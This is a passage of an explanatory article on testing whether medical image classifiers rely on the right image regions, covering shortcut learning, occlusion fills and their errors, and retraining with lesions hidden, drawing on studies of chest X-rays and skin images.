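# Testing whether a medical image model relies on the right part of the image by altering its input

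## What it means for a model to rely on the right part of an image

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Most classifiers are neural networks that learn from thousands of labeled images ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the label applies. The labels don't specify which part of the image to use, so the network can get the diagnosis right by relying on something no doctor would accept as a reason, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. To check for this, a tester can change one part of the image, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the scores before and after.

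A classifier's accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a statistical review, describes this area as the probability that a random diseased person scores higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 1 means that every diseased case scores higher than every healthy case, and 0.5 is chance. Because the AUC depends only on how cases rank against each other, it can change with the cases being compared. In the best-known example of a misleading classifier, the choice of cases accounted for most of the difference in AUC.

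### A network that could tell hospitals apart

A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network around Indiana University. The pneumonia rates were wildly different. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried the label, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on patients the networks had never met. Indiana served only as an outside test. These are the AUCs:

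| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network that scored 0.931 got only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, about what the networks trained at a single hospital scored on that hospital's patients. Training on both hospitals had barely improved its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones within either. The gain came from comparisons between hospitals, which are easy because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. In roughly 73% of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's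 pneumonia rate would get all of those pairs right. It would tie on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, and each tie counts as half, so it should score about 0.86. Zech and colleagues built that model, and it scored 0.861.

To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. A separate network trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 35.7 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

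This second network shows only that the information is in the image, not that a pneumonia network uses it. A further experiment by Zech and colleagues is stronger evidence that one does. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are uncertain because that test set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise on the pooled test is hard to explain unless the network had learned to identify the hospital.

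Those networks are now outdated, but the information they picked up is still available to newer ones. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, took the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a network turns an image) of 18 public models released between 2020 and 2026. Using these embeddings, a linear classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, compared with 0.319 for always guessing the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466, compared with 0.203 for the same kind of guessing. Again, a diagnosis model could use this information, but these results don't prove that any particular one does.

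### Why accuracy leaves the question open

Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show which rule a model uses, because several rules can give the same answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by using shape, by using position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work well on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures cannot show which one the network learned. When the experimenters moved the objects, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

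Testing a model at another hospital catches shortcuts that work only at the original hospital, but it misses those that work at every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by putting in a chest drain, so a network that detects drains could score well at any hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department such a network might miss the patients who have no drain yet, who are the ones in need of a diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give the same warning about external tests of COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on new kinds of data, but a network that relies on drains might never fail in that way, which is a reason to define a shortcut by its relation to the disease instead.

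Splitting the test images into groups helps a little. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. A simple classifier on top of its image network reached an AUC of 0.839 for pneumothorax. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the classifier's scores were further from 0.5 when the image showed a drain. Pedersen and colleagues read this as a sign of a shortcut. It may be, but patients with drains also differ from patients without them in many other ways. The drain labels were also poor, since three of the five "no drain" images that the team inspected did show a drain. Ideally, one would compare the same patient's X-ray with and without the drain.

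### Reliance

That comparison is the basis of the definition. Reliance is how much a model's output changes when a given part of the input changes and the rest stays fixed. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on image $x$, and $T$ for an edit that changes one part of the image, for example by painting over a marker. Over $n$ images,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i) - f(T(x_i))\big].$$

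If the score averages 0.80 on the original images and 0.55 after the edit, the reliance is 0.25. A negative value means that the edit raised the average score. The reliance can be zero even when the model uses a marker on every image, because removing the marker might raise half the scores by 0.2 and lower the other half by 0.2. A tester should therefore also look at the spread of the changes. The reliance depends on the edit as well as on the part of the image being edited. Painting a lung black and painting it grey are two different $T$s and may give different values.

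Two older definitions are closely related. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) takes the model's average output when a concept is set to "present" minus its average output when the concept is set to "absent", which statisticians call an average treatment effect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" as the model's expected error after scrambling one variable divided by its expected error before, so 1 means no reliance. Computing this ratio requires the true diagnoses, while computing $f(x) - f(T(x))$ does not. The ratio also measures harm to accuracy, and a model's scores can shift a good deal before its errors do.

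A classifier's performance can be associated with a feature of the image that the classifier does not rely on. *DDxBasis* (2026), a study of medical classifiers built on frozen image networks, gives an example. On chest X-rays, the AUC was slightly higher when the rotation of the film pointed towards the right answer than when it pointed away, a gap of 0.046. The gap remained, at 0.051, after the researchers filled in the black corners of the rotated films, reducing them from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%. The classifier was therefore not using the corners, and the gap came from something else in those films. The same study found a larger gap, 0.225, for the view position (the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest) and counts that as reliance. By the formula above it is still an association, because nobody had changed the view while holding the patient fixed.

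Computing reliance requires only two runs of the model per image. The tester can do this with what Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call black-box access, which means the tester can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs, but cannot see the model's weights or activations. With a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text, the tester may get only a "yes" or a "no". In that case $f$ is 1 or 0, and the average can still be computed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because it lets them try cases that have not yet come up in practice.

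Casper and colleagues are less satisfied with this kind of test, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the result depends on which ones the tester thinks of. In the pneumonia study, for example, a network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without a single error. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand, that the emergency department's scanners stored films with black and white reversed, a feature nobody would have thought to alter in advance.

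### Causal alignment

A model should rely on the region of interest, the organ or lesion a clinician would examine to answer the question, and not on the hospital's token. It is causally aligned when it meets both requirements, so that its output changes when the clinical evidence changes and stays the same when only irrelevant factors change.

A model can meet either condition and fail the other. Suppose that an X-ray may show a white patch in the lung, which is evidence of pneumonia, and a letter "P" for "portable scanner", which is not. Two invented models give these scores:

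| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and letter | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Patch only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Letter only | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Model A meets the first condition, since removing the patch lowers its score by 0.5 whether or not the letter is there. It fails the second, since removing the letter lowers the score by 0.3. With a cut-off at 0.5 it still gets all four images right, and its AUC on them is 1. The flaw causes errors when the evidence is weak. If a faint patch adds only 0.25, a sick patient without the letter scores 0.35 and ranks below a healthy patient with it, who scores 0.4. Model B meets the second condition but fails the first, because it ignores the image and no edit changes its score. Such a model is plausible, since models that receive only the question can score well on some medical image tests.

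In practice both conditions are matters of degree, and someone has to decide how small a change counts as none. *DDxBasis* set its threshold, a gap of 0.05, before any results were known, which at least prevented the threshold from being chosen to suit the outcome.

The conditions also depend on distinguishing what in the image causes the model's output from what the disease causes in the image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) deals with the first question, treating the classifier as the causal system, with pixels as causes and the diagnosis as the effect. Input tests can answer this question because an experimenter can set the pixels at will. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes the second, with the disease and the confounding factor together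 producing the image. Prediction goes in the opposite direction, from the image to the disease.

Altering the image cannot by itself show whether a model relies on the right evidence, because that judgment requires medical knowledge. For example, a pneumothorax can lead a surgeon to insert a chest drain, which then appears on the X-ray, so the disease is an indirect cause of those pixels. An input test can establish that the drain raises the model's score, but the tester needs medical knowledge to recognize that the drain is the wrong evidence for finding an untreated pneumothorax. The tester must apply that knowledge when deciding which edits count as clinical and which as irrelevant.

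The phrase "causal alignment" also names a way of training models. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, start from a mask, a map that marks which pixels belong to a region, in this case the area that radiologists judged abnormal. For each training image $x_i$ they compute a counterfactual $x_i^*$, a nearby image on which the model would give a different diagnosis. Then they penalise whatever part of that change falls outside the mask $m_i$:

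$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert (x_i^* - x_i)\odot(1-m_i)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The factor $1 - m_i$ is zero inside the marked area, so changes there add nothing to the penalty. Training minimises this penalty together with the ordinary classification error.

Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by adding a shortcut to the images. They put a "+" in the corner of every malignant training image and a "−" in the corner of every benign one, then assigned the symbols at random in the test images. On lung scans, an ordinary network classified 53.5% of the test images correctly, little better than chance. The penalty raised accuracy to 70.1%, and adding a stage that made the network describe the lesion before judging it raised accuracy to 72.2%. A classifier given only the marked area reached 78.9%. On mammograms, the same four figures were 59.2%, 63.3%, 65.6% and 72.6%.

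This method trains a model, and it needs the model's gradients and an expert's mask for every training image. A test examines how a finished model behaves without changing it. The penalty mainly trains the model to meet the second condition, that irrelevant changes should not matter, and leaves the first to the ordinary classification error. A model trained this way may well be better, but it still needs the test. Liu and colleagues checked theirs partly with heatmaps that highlight the areas behind a decision, and on the lung scans about a quarter of the highlighted area still lay outside the radiologists' marks.

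Such heatmaps are one kind of saliency map, which estimates how important each pixel was to a model's output, usually from the model's gradients or activations. Altering the input measures the effect of pixels directly, because the tester changes them and records how the output changes.

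## Covering part of an image and choosing what fills the gap

The simplest way to alter an input is occlusion, in which the tester covers a region of the image with a fill, such as black, grey or blur, and runs the model again. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that this works even on a vendor's closed product. The tester has to choose which region to cover and what to fill it with, and choosing the fill is much harder.

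### Sliding patches and chosen regions

The method goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a photo classifier was finding the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They covered one part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the output, and repeated this with the square at different positions across the whole picture. To make a map, a tester subtracts the score at each position from the original score and stores the difference at that location. A positive value means covering the spot lowered the score, so the spot was supporting the answer, and a negative value means covering it raised the score.

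One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature inside the network responded to the lettering, but the output depended most on the wheel, so inspecting that feature would have suggested the wrong part of the car.

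The cost depends on how finely the square moves. If a square of side $p$ moves in steps of $s$ pixels across an image of side $W$, the model must run

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

times, plus once on the original. For an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel square moving 16 pixels at a time takes 169 runs. Covering one pixel at a time takes 50,176, and Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, warn that this can mean several hours per image. Microscope slides are far larger than X-rays, and methods that cover random combinations of patches need thousands of runs for each slide, according to Innani and colleagues.

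A small patch gives a sharp map but may cover only part of a lesion, and the rest may be enough to keep the model's score high. A large patch covers the whole lesion along with its surroundings, so the tester can't tell which mattered. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. There is no reason to expect 35 pixels to suit a small lung nodule. Singh and colleagues say the choice usually depends on the size of the feature and the computing budget.

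A single patch can also miss evidence that appears in two places. If both lungs show the disease, covering a spot in one of them may not change the model's output. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested this on X-rays where experts had marked findings in both lungs. Sliding an 8-pixel black square across the image picked out both lungs in 37.0% of these cases. Their method, MedFocus, which can cover both lungs at once, picked out both in 87.8%. Some of that gap may arise because they kept only the top tenth of the values when they turned the sliding-square maps into boxes.

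MedFocus covers whole anatomical regions, which makes it similar to targeted occlusion. In targeted occlusion, a clinician marks the region of interest before anyone sees the model's response, and the tester covers exactly that region. This measures the model's reliance on the region with only two runs per image. Fixing the region in advance also prevents the tester from picking whichever of 169 patch positions shows the largest change, since some will show a large change by chance. A sliding patch is still useful for finding things that nobody thought to list, such as a token in the corner. The tester can then cover the token on a fresh set of images.

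### Two causes of the same drop

Covering a lesion removes evidence, but it also adds a box that probably never appeared in the training images. The model may respond erratically to an image unlike those it was trained on, which is called an out-of-distribution image. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing lesion, the box, or both.

Let $x$ be the original film, $T(x)$ the covered one, and $x_0$ the film that the same patient would have had without the lesion. Then

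$$f(x)-f(T(x)) = \underbrace{f(x)-f(x_0)}_{\text{lesion effect}} + \underbrace{f(x_0)-f(T(x))}_{\text{fill error}} .$$

The tester wants the lesion effect but can measure only the sum, because $x_0$ doesn't normally exist. The fill error is positive if the fill itself lowers the score, and negative if traces of the lesion remain or the fill happens to look like disease.

The fill error can be large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original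 network probably failed mainly because the damage was unfamiliar. The comparison doesn't exactly separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar damage, because a retrained network may learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel squares in 10,000 photographs to see how this changed a network's predictions. As the squares accumulated, the predictions of a ResNet-50 drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the team covered the least important parts of the picture first, and with a quarter of the picture covered, they were mostly unrelated to its content. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for the effect that the way pixels are removed has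 on the output, beyond the effect of losing the information in those pixels.

Jain and colleagues found a remedy in vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process each as a separate unit, or token. They could delete the tokens for the covered area instead of filling it, and the answers became far more stable. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property. A tester with black-box access can't delete tokens, because that requires changing the model's computation. However, Jain and colleagues also covered parts of images with ordinary black squares, and the transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet. Their networks predate 2025 and classified everyday photographs, so the size of the bias in a current medical model has to be measured separately.

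### What each fill removes and adds

All the fills fit one formula. If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the covered region and 0 elsewhere, and $b$ holds the fill, then

$$T(x) = x\odot(1-m) + b\odot m .$$

Filling the region with black sets $b$ to zero. This removes everything in the region but adds a dark shape with a sharp border. On an X-ray, dark areas are where the rays passed through easily, as they do through air, so a black box over the lung isn't neutral and could even add evidence for a model that looks for air trapped beside the lung. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give an example from pressure recordings of the oesophagus in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. Low values in these recordings are the sign that normal muscle contractions are absent, so a region filled with black looks like the disease.

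Grey, usually the average value of the dataset, removes as much of the image as black does and contrasts less with its surroundings, but it still leaves a flat patch with an edge. Many networks, including Zeiler and Fergus's, subtract the average from every image before processing it, so grey becomes zero. The network has not learned to treat zero as "nothing there". Jain and colleagues found much the same bias when they replaced black with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels.

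Filling the gap with random pixels, or noise, removes the content but adds a fine texture that no tissue has. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits this method to Zhou and colleagues, who used it in place of Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. A milder version draws the random values from the image's own range of brightness.

Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the broad pattern of light and dark. It may erase a hairline fracture, but pneumonia that whitens half a lung will largely remain visible. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and they could still roughly recognise objects even after blurring the whole photograph. If the model's output changes little after blurring, the reason may be that the evidence is still there.

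Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added a little noise. They did this mainly to hide the outline of the cover, which can itself carry information about the diagnosis. They used the fill to compare heatmap methods without retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found a persistent bias related to blurriness in both this procedure and Hooker and colleagues' retraining procedure.

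Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with natural-looking tissue. This can avoid the visible box and border that a plain fill leaves, but someone has to check the result. The generative model may leave part of the lesion in place, add a new abnormality, or produce a texture that looks normal to a radiologist but still affects the network's output.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a model gives a chest X-ray with a lung nodule a cancer score of 0.80 and would give the same film without the nodule 0.50. The lesion effect is then 0.30. These are made-up results for three fills:

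| Fill | Score after covering | Measured change | Fill error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Blur | 0.68 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Inpainting | 0.53 | 0.27 | −0.03 |

A tester who filled the gap with black would report 1.5 times the true effect, and one who used blur would report less than half of it. A real tester would not have the last column and could not tell from the other numbers which fill came closest. Agreement between several fills helps only to a degree, because black, grey and noise all leave a visible patch and can be wrong in the same direction.

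### Comparisons on medical images

Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, compared six fills on microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contained breast cancer. Their classifier was 98.62% accurate. For inpainting, they trained a generative model only on normal tissue, so that it would paint normal tissue over a tumour. In 100 tumour images, they gradually covered the areas a heatmap ranked as important and tracked the classifier's tumour probability. The table gives the average probability across these steps for one heatmap method, Full-Grad. It also gives a standard measure of how different the image looks from the original after the first step, where 0 means identical.

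| Fill | Visual difference from original | Average tumour probability |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.111 | 0.486 |
| Random values from the image | 0.084 | 0.382 |
| Average colour | 0.080 | 0.372 |
| Estimate from neighbours, with noise | 0.078 | 0.379 |
| Blur | 0.070 | 0.477 |
| Inpainting | 0.038 | 0.534 |

The average tumour probability ranged from 0.37 to 0.53 depending on the fill, although the classifier, images and heatmaps stayed the same. Painted-in normal tissue lowered it the least. Either the cruder fills lower the probability by themselves, or the inpainting left some of the tumour behind, and these figures aren't enough to determine which. Black changed the image's appearance more than the average colour did but lowered the tumour probability less, so how strange an image looks is a poor guide to its fill error. The measure of visual difference is also weak evidence for inpainting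 because a tool that left the tumour untouched would get a perfect score of 0.

Afshar and colleagues support inpainting partly by ranking seven heatmap methods twice, first by their overlap with the marked tumour and then by how fast covering the highlighted areas lowered the classifier's score. With inpainting, five of the seven methods had the same rank both times (71%), compared with three for the best of the other fills (42%). But five of the methods overlapped the tumour almost equally, between 0.644 and 0.648, so their order may be little more than chance. The comparison also assumes that the classifier relies on the marked tumour, which is what an occlusion test is meant to check.

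Geiger and colleagues found that the best simple fill depends on the kind of image. They worked with integrated gradients, a heatmap method that compares an image with a "baseline" image meant to contain no evidence. The method needs the model's gradients, so it isn't an input test, but choosing a baseline raises the same problem as choosing a fill. They measured how much of each heatmap fell outside the diseased area that experts had marked, so lower is better:

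| Baseline | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Generated healthy version | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Filling the gap with black worked far better than the other simple baselines on brain scans, but white and blur both worked better than black on chest X-rays. Using a healthy version of the same image, generated here by a diffusion model, worked best on all three datasets, although it barely improved on blur for chest X-rays.

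Geiger and colleagues ran into the two-cause problem. They replaced pixels in order of their importance on a heatmap and measured the classifier's confidence. As a check, they built a heatmap that lay entirely inside the experts' marks. If the classifier relied on the marked disease and the fill did no harm, replacing those pixels should have lowered the confidence quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. The classifier may have been using information outside the marks, or the damage done by the fill may have had a larger effect. They could not tell which, and decided not to use such tests to measure whether a heatmap was faithful.

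### Black boxes that beat realistic tissue

The best evidence that a tester should not always inpaint comes from the experiments with MedFocus. Xiong and colleagues asked six open vision-language models whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding. They kept only the cases where painting over the expert-marked area with RadEdit, an image-editing model, flipped a correct answer and editing the rest of the image did not. This left 1,880 cases in which the marked area was known to matter to the model.

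MedFocus then looks for that area by covering 11 anatomical regions and four left-right pairs in turn, and recording how far the probability of the original answer falls each time. It returns the region that causes the largest fall when covered. Xiong and colleagues tried two fills and two shapes of cover. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the returned region and the experts' marks, divided by their combined area. Precision is the share of the returned area that the experts had marked, and recall is the share of the marked area that MedFocus returned. All three are percentages.

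| Shape of cover | Fill | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the region | Inpainting | 32.66 | 45.15 | 65.00 |
| Outline of the region | Black | 33.76 | 43.60 | 69.70 |
| Rectangle | Inpainting | 32.27 | 44.54 | 64.78 |
| Rectangle | Black | 37.93 | 45.37 | 77.68 |

Black rectangles performed best, mostly by recovering more of the marked area. This is more striking because RadEdit was also used to select the cases, and any bias from that should have favoured inpainting. On a subset of the cases, the overlap was 45.55 for black rectangles, 41.08 for inpainted healthy tissue, and 32.16 for tissue painted to show a different disease.

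A black box might disturb the model wherever it is placed, so Xiong and colleagues also tested a box of the same size in another location, chosen by reflecting the original box through the centre of the image. When the box covered the region that MedFocus had chosen, the original answer had an average probability of 0.22 (median 0.09). When it covered the reflected location, the average was 0.57 (median 0.70). The position of the box therefore matters, and the effect isn't just a response to black pixels. But 0.57 is not high for an answer that the model had preferred. If the models started out nearly certain, the reflected box lowered the probability by around 0.4. Some of that drop may come from hiding real evidence, because the reflection of a box over one lung falls largely on the other lung, which may be diseased too.

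These results are consistent with the case for inpainting if we separate locating evidence from measuring reliance. To locate evidence, a tester only needs to rank the regions correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the true effects are 0.30 for the left lung, 0.05 for the right lung and 0 for the heart, and that a black box lowers the score by a further 0.15 wherever it is placed. The measured changes are then 0.45, 0.20 and 0.15. The left lung still ranks first, so the tester locates the evidence correctly, but would report a reliance of 0.15 on the heart, which has no true effect. Now suppose that inpainting adds no error of its own but removes only a third of the evidence. The measured changes are then 0.10, about 0.02 and 0. The result for the heart is correct, but the gap between the lungs has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.08, so a little random variation could reverse their order.

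Filling regions with black ranks them correctly only if the error it introduces is about the same for every region. If the error grows with the size of the box, large regions are unfairly favored, and the lungs are the largest regions on a chest X-ray. Xiong and colleagues show examples where MedFocus chose a smaller region, and most of their questions did concern the lungs, but for nodules it tended to return a whole lung. On VinDr-CXR, one of their three datasets, where the marked areas are much smaller, MedFocus had higher overlap than the sliding 8-pixel square (14.86 against 13.62) but lower precision (16.00 against 22.13).

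Covering parts of an image with black rectangles is a reasonable first step for finding where a model gets its evidence. To measure how much the model relies on a region, the tester needs a fill that introduces little error of its own. The tester should also report the result for at least one other fill, so that readers can see how much the measurement depends on the choice of fill.

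## Retraining without the organ or lesion to see what the surroundings predict

A retraining test avoids the disturbance that an unfamiliar patch causes by training a new network on images that all contain the patch. The tester hides the region of interest in every image, trains the network with the original diagnoses as labels, and tests it on altered images of other patients. If the new network does better than chance, it must be using something that the alteration left visible.

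### What a good score proves

Let $T(x)$ be the image with the region hidden, $y$ the diagnosis and $g$ the new network. If $g$ has an AUC well above 0.5 on new patients, then $T(x)$ contains information about $y$. This is a finding about the dataset and gives no direct evidence about $f$, a model trained on whole images, because the test does not use $f$.

Suppose the lungs on an X-ray match the diagnosis in 90% of patients, and so does some feature of the film's border. A network $f$ trained on whole films could reach 90% accuracy by using the lungs, the border or both. A network retrained with the lungs hidden would reach 90% whichever $f$ used. To find out what $f$ uses, a tester has to mask the input of $f$ itself, as Sourget and colleagues (2025) did.

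A poor score is weaker evidence than a good one. If $g$ stays at 0.5, this network found no predictive information with this amount of data, but a better one might. Most of the networks in the experiments below date from 2024 or earlier and are outdated as classifiers, but their good scores are still evidence about those datasets because a newer network can use the same information.

### Skin images with the lesion covered

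Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, applied the test to dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection from clinics in several countries, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They trained networks to distinguish melanoma from two harmless growths, moles and seborrheic keratoses.

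The team trained and tested new networks at each of four stages. The first networks received whole images. For the second stage, the team blacked out everything within the lesion's outline, which removed its colours and patterns but left its silhouette. They then covered the silhouette with a black rectangle, which hid the shape of the border but not the lesion's size. Finally, they enlarged every rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of a 299-by-299 image, to hide the size as well. The final images showed none of the features that dermatologists' checklists score.

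The original paper plots the results as graphs. In a follow-up, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, list the AUCs:

| Image | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out, silhouette visible | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

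As a check, the team trained and tested a network on completely black images. Its AUC was 0.50, so the procedure doesn't produce good scores when the images contain no information.

With 70% of the image covered, the networks did as well on the Atlas as on ISIC, so whatever they found in the outer part of the ISIC images also works on a separate collection. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share a bias from the way people took the pictures. If so, testing on outside data, the usual check for shortcuts, would have missed it. The researchers think the outer part is unlikely to hold real medical information, because no checklist uses it. It may be too early to rule that out, since the skin around a mole can show the patient's age and sun damage, both of which are linked to melanoma.

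The paper also points out that networks trained on images with the lesion removed beat dermatologists, who had an AUC of 0.67 in a cited study. This comparison is weak. In that study, 157 German dermatologists filled in an electronic questionnaire about 100 ISIC images, 80 of moles and 20 of melanomas. The networks were tested on different images, including seborrheic keratoses, and a change of images can by itself change an AUC. The networks tested on ISIC had also trained on labeled images from the same collection, while the doctors had only the pictures and couldn't ask, as they would in a clinic, whether the lesion was growing, itching or bleeding.

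A comparison on the same images gives the opposite result. The Atlas includes a score for each lesion on a seven-point checklist of features that doctors look for. These scores reach an AUC of 0.917 on the 872 images, compared with 0.715 for the networks with 70% of the image covered. The checklist probably has an advantage on the Atlas, because the editors seem to have picked many cases as good teaching examples, but the gap is large.

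Bissoto and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal by checking both collections by hand for seven possible sources: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. Each was at most modestly correlated with malignancy. Networks could detect all seven in ISIC images even when 90% of the picture was covered, with AUCs from 0.713 for gel bubbles to 0.979 for patches, so a diagnosis network could combine several weak cues. The team thought it more likely that the main cause was something people can't see, such as small differences in equipment.

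They also compared which images the networks treated as similar. Networks trained with a rectangle over the lesion grouped images largely by the lesion's size and position. A network trained on whole images grouped large and small lesions together and seemed to use a wider mix of features. The evidence is only a few hand-picked examples, but it suggests that hiding the lesion changed what the networks learned, so the features they use are a poor guide to those a whole-image network uses.

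The reverse test hides the surroundings and keeps the lesion. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, did this with 600 test images from an ISIC competition. The AUC for melanoma was 0.872 on whole images and 0.825 with the background blacked out. When the team also cropped each image to the lesion and enlarged it, the AUC returned to 0.875. The extra detail may have made up for the missing skin, or a small lesion on a black field may be hard to learn from. Either way, the result suggests that the surroundings add little once the lesion is visible, even though the other experiments found that they can predict melanoma.

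### Hidden lungs and the source of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, most papers on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays took all their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their other images from older datasets. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) tested whether a network could tell which dataset an X-ray came from when most of the lungs were hidden.

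They used the COVID-19 repository, which then held 144 frontal X-rays, and three older datasets: one from the NIH, one called CheXpert, and a set of children's X-rays from the website Kaggle. They scaled each film so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and put a black square 300 pixels wide over the centre, covering up to 69% of the film. Then they trained AlexNet, an early image network, to name the dataset. In another run they used a 240-pixel square, evened out the contrast and trimmed the top and bottom of the films, in case contrast or proportions were revealing the source. These are the AUCs for telling each pair of datasets apart:

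| Datasets | 300-pixel square | 240-pixel square, evened and trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| NIH and children's | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert and children's | 0.999 | 0.991 |
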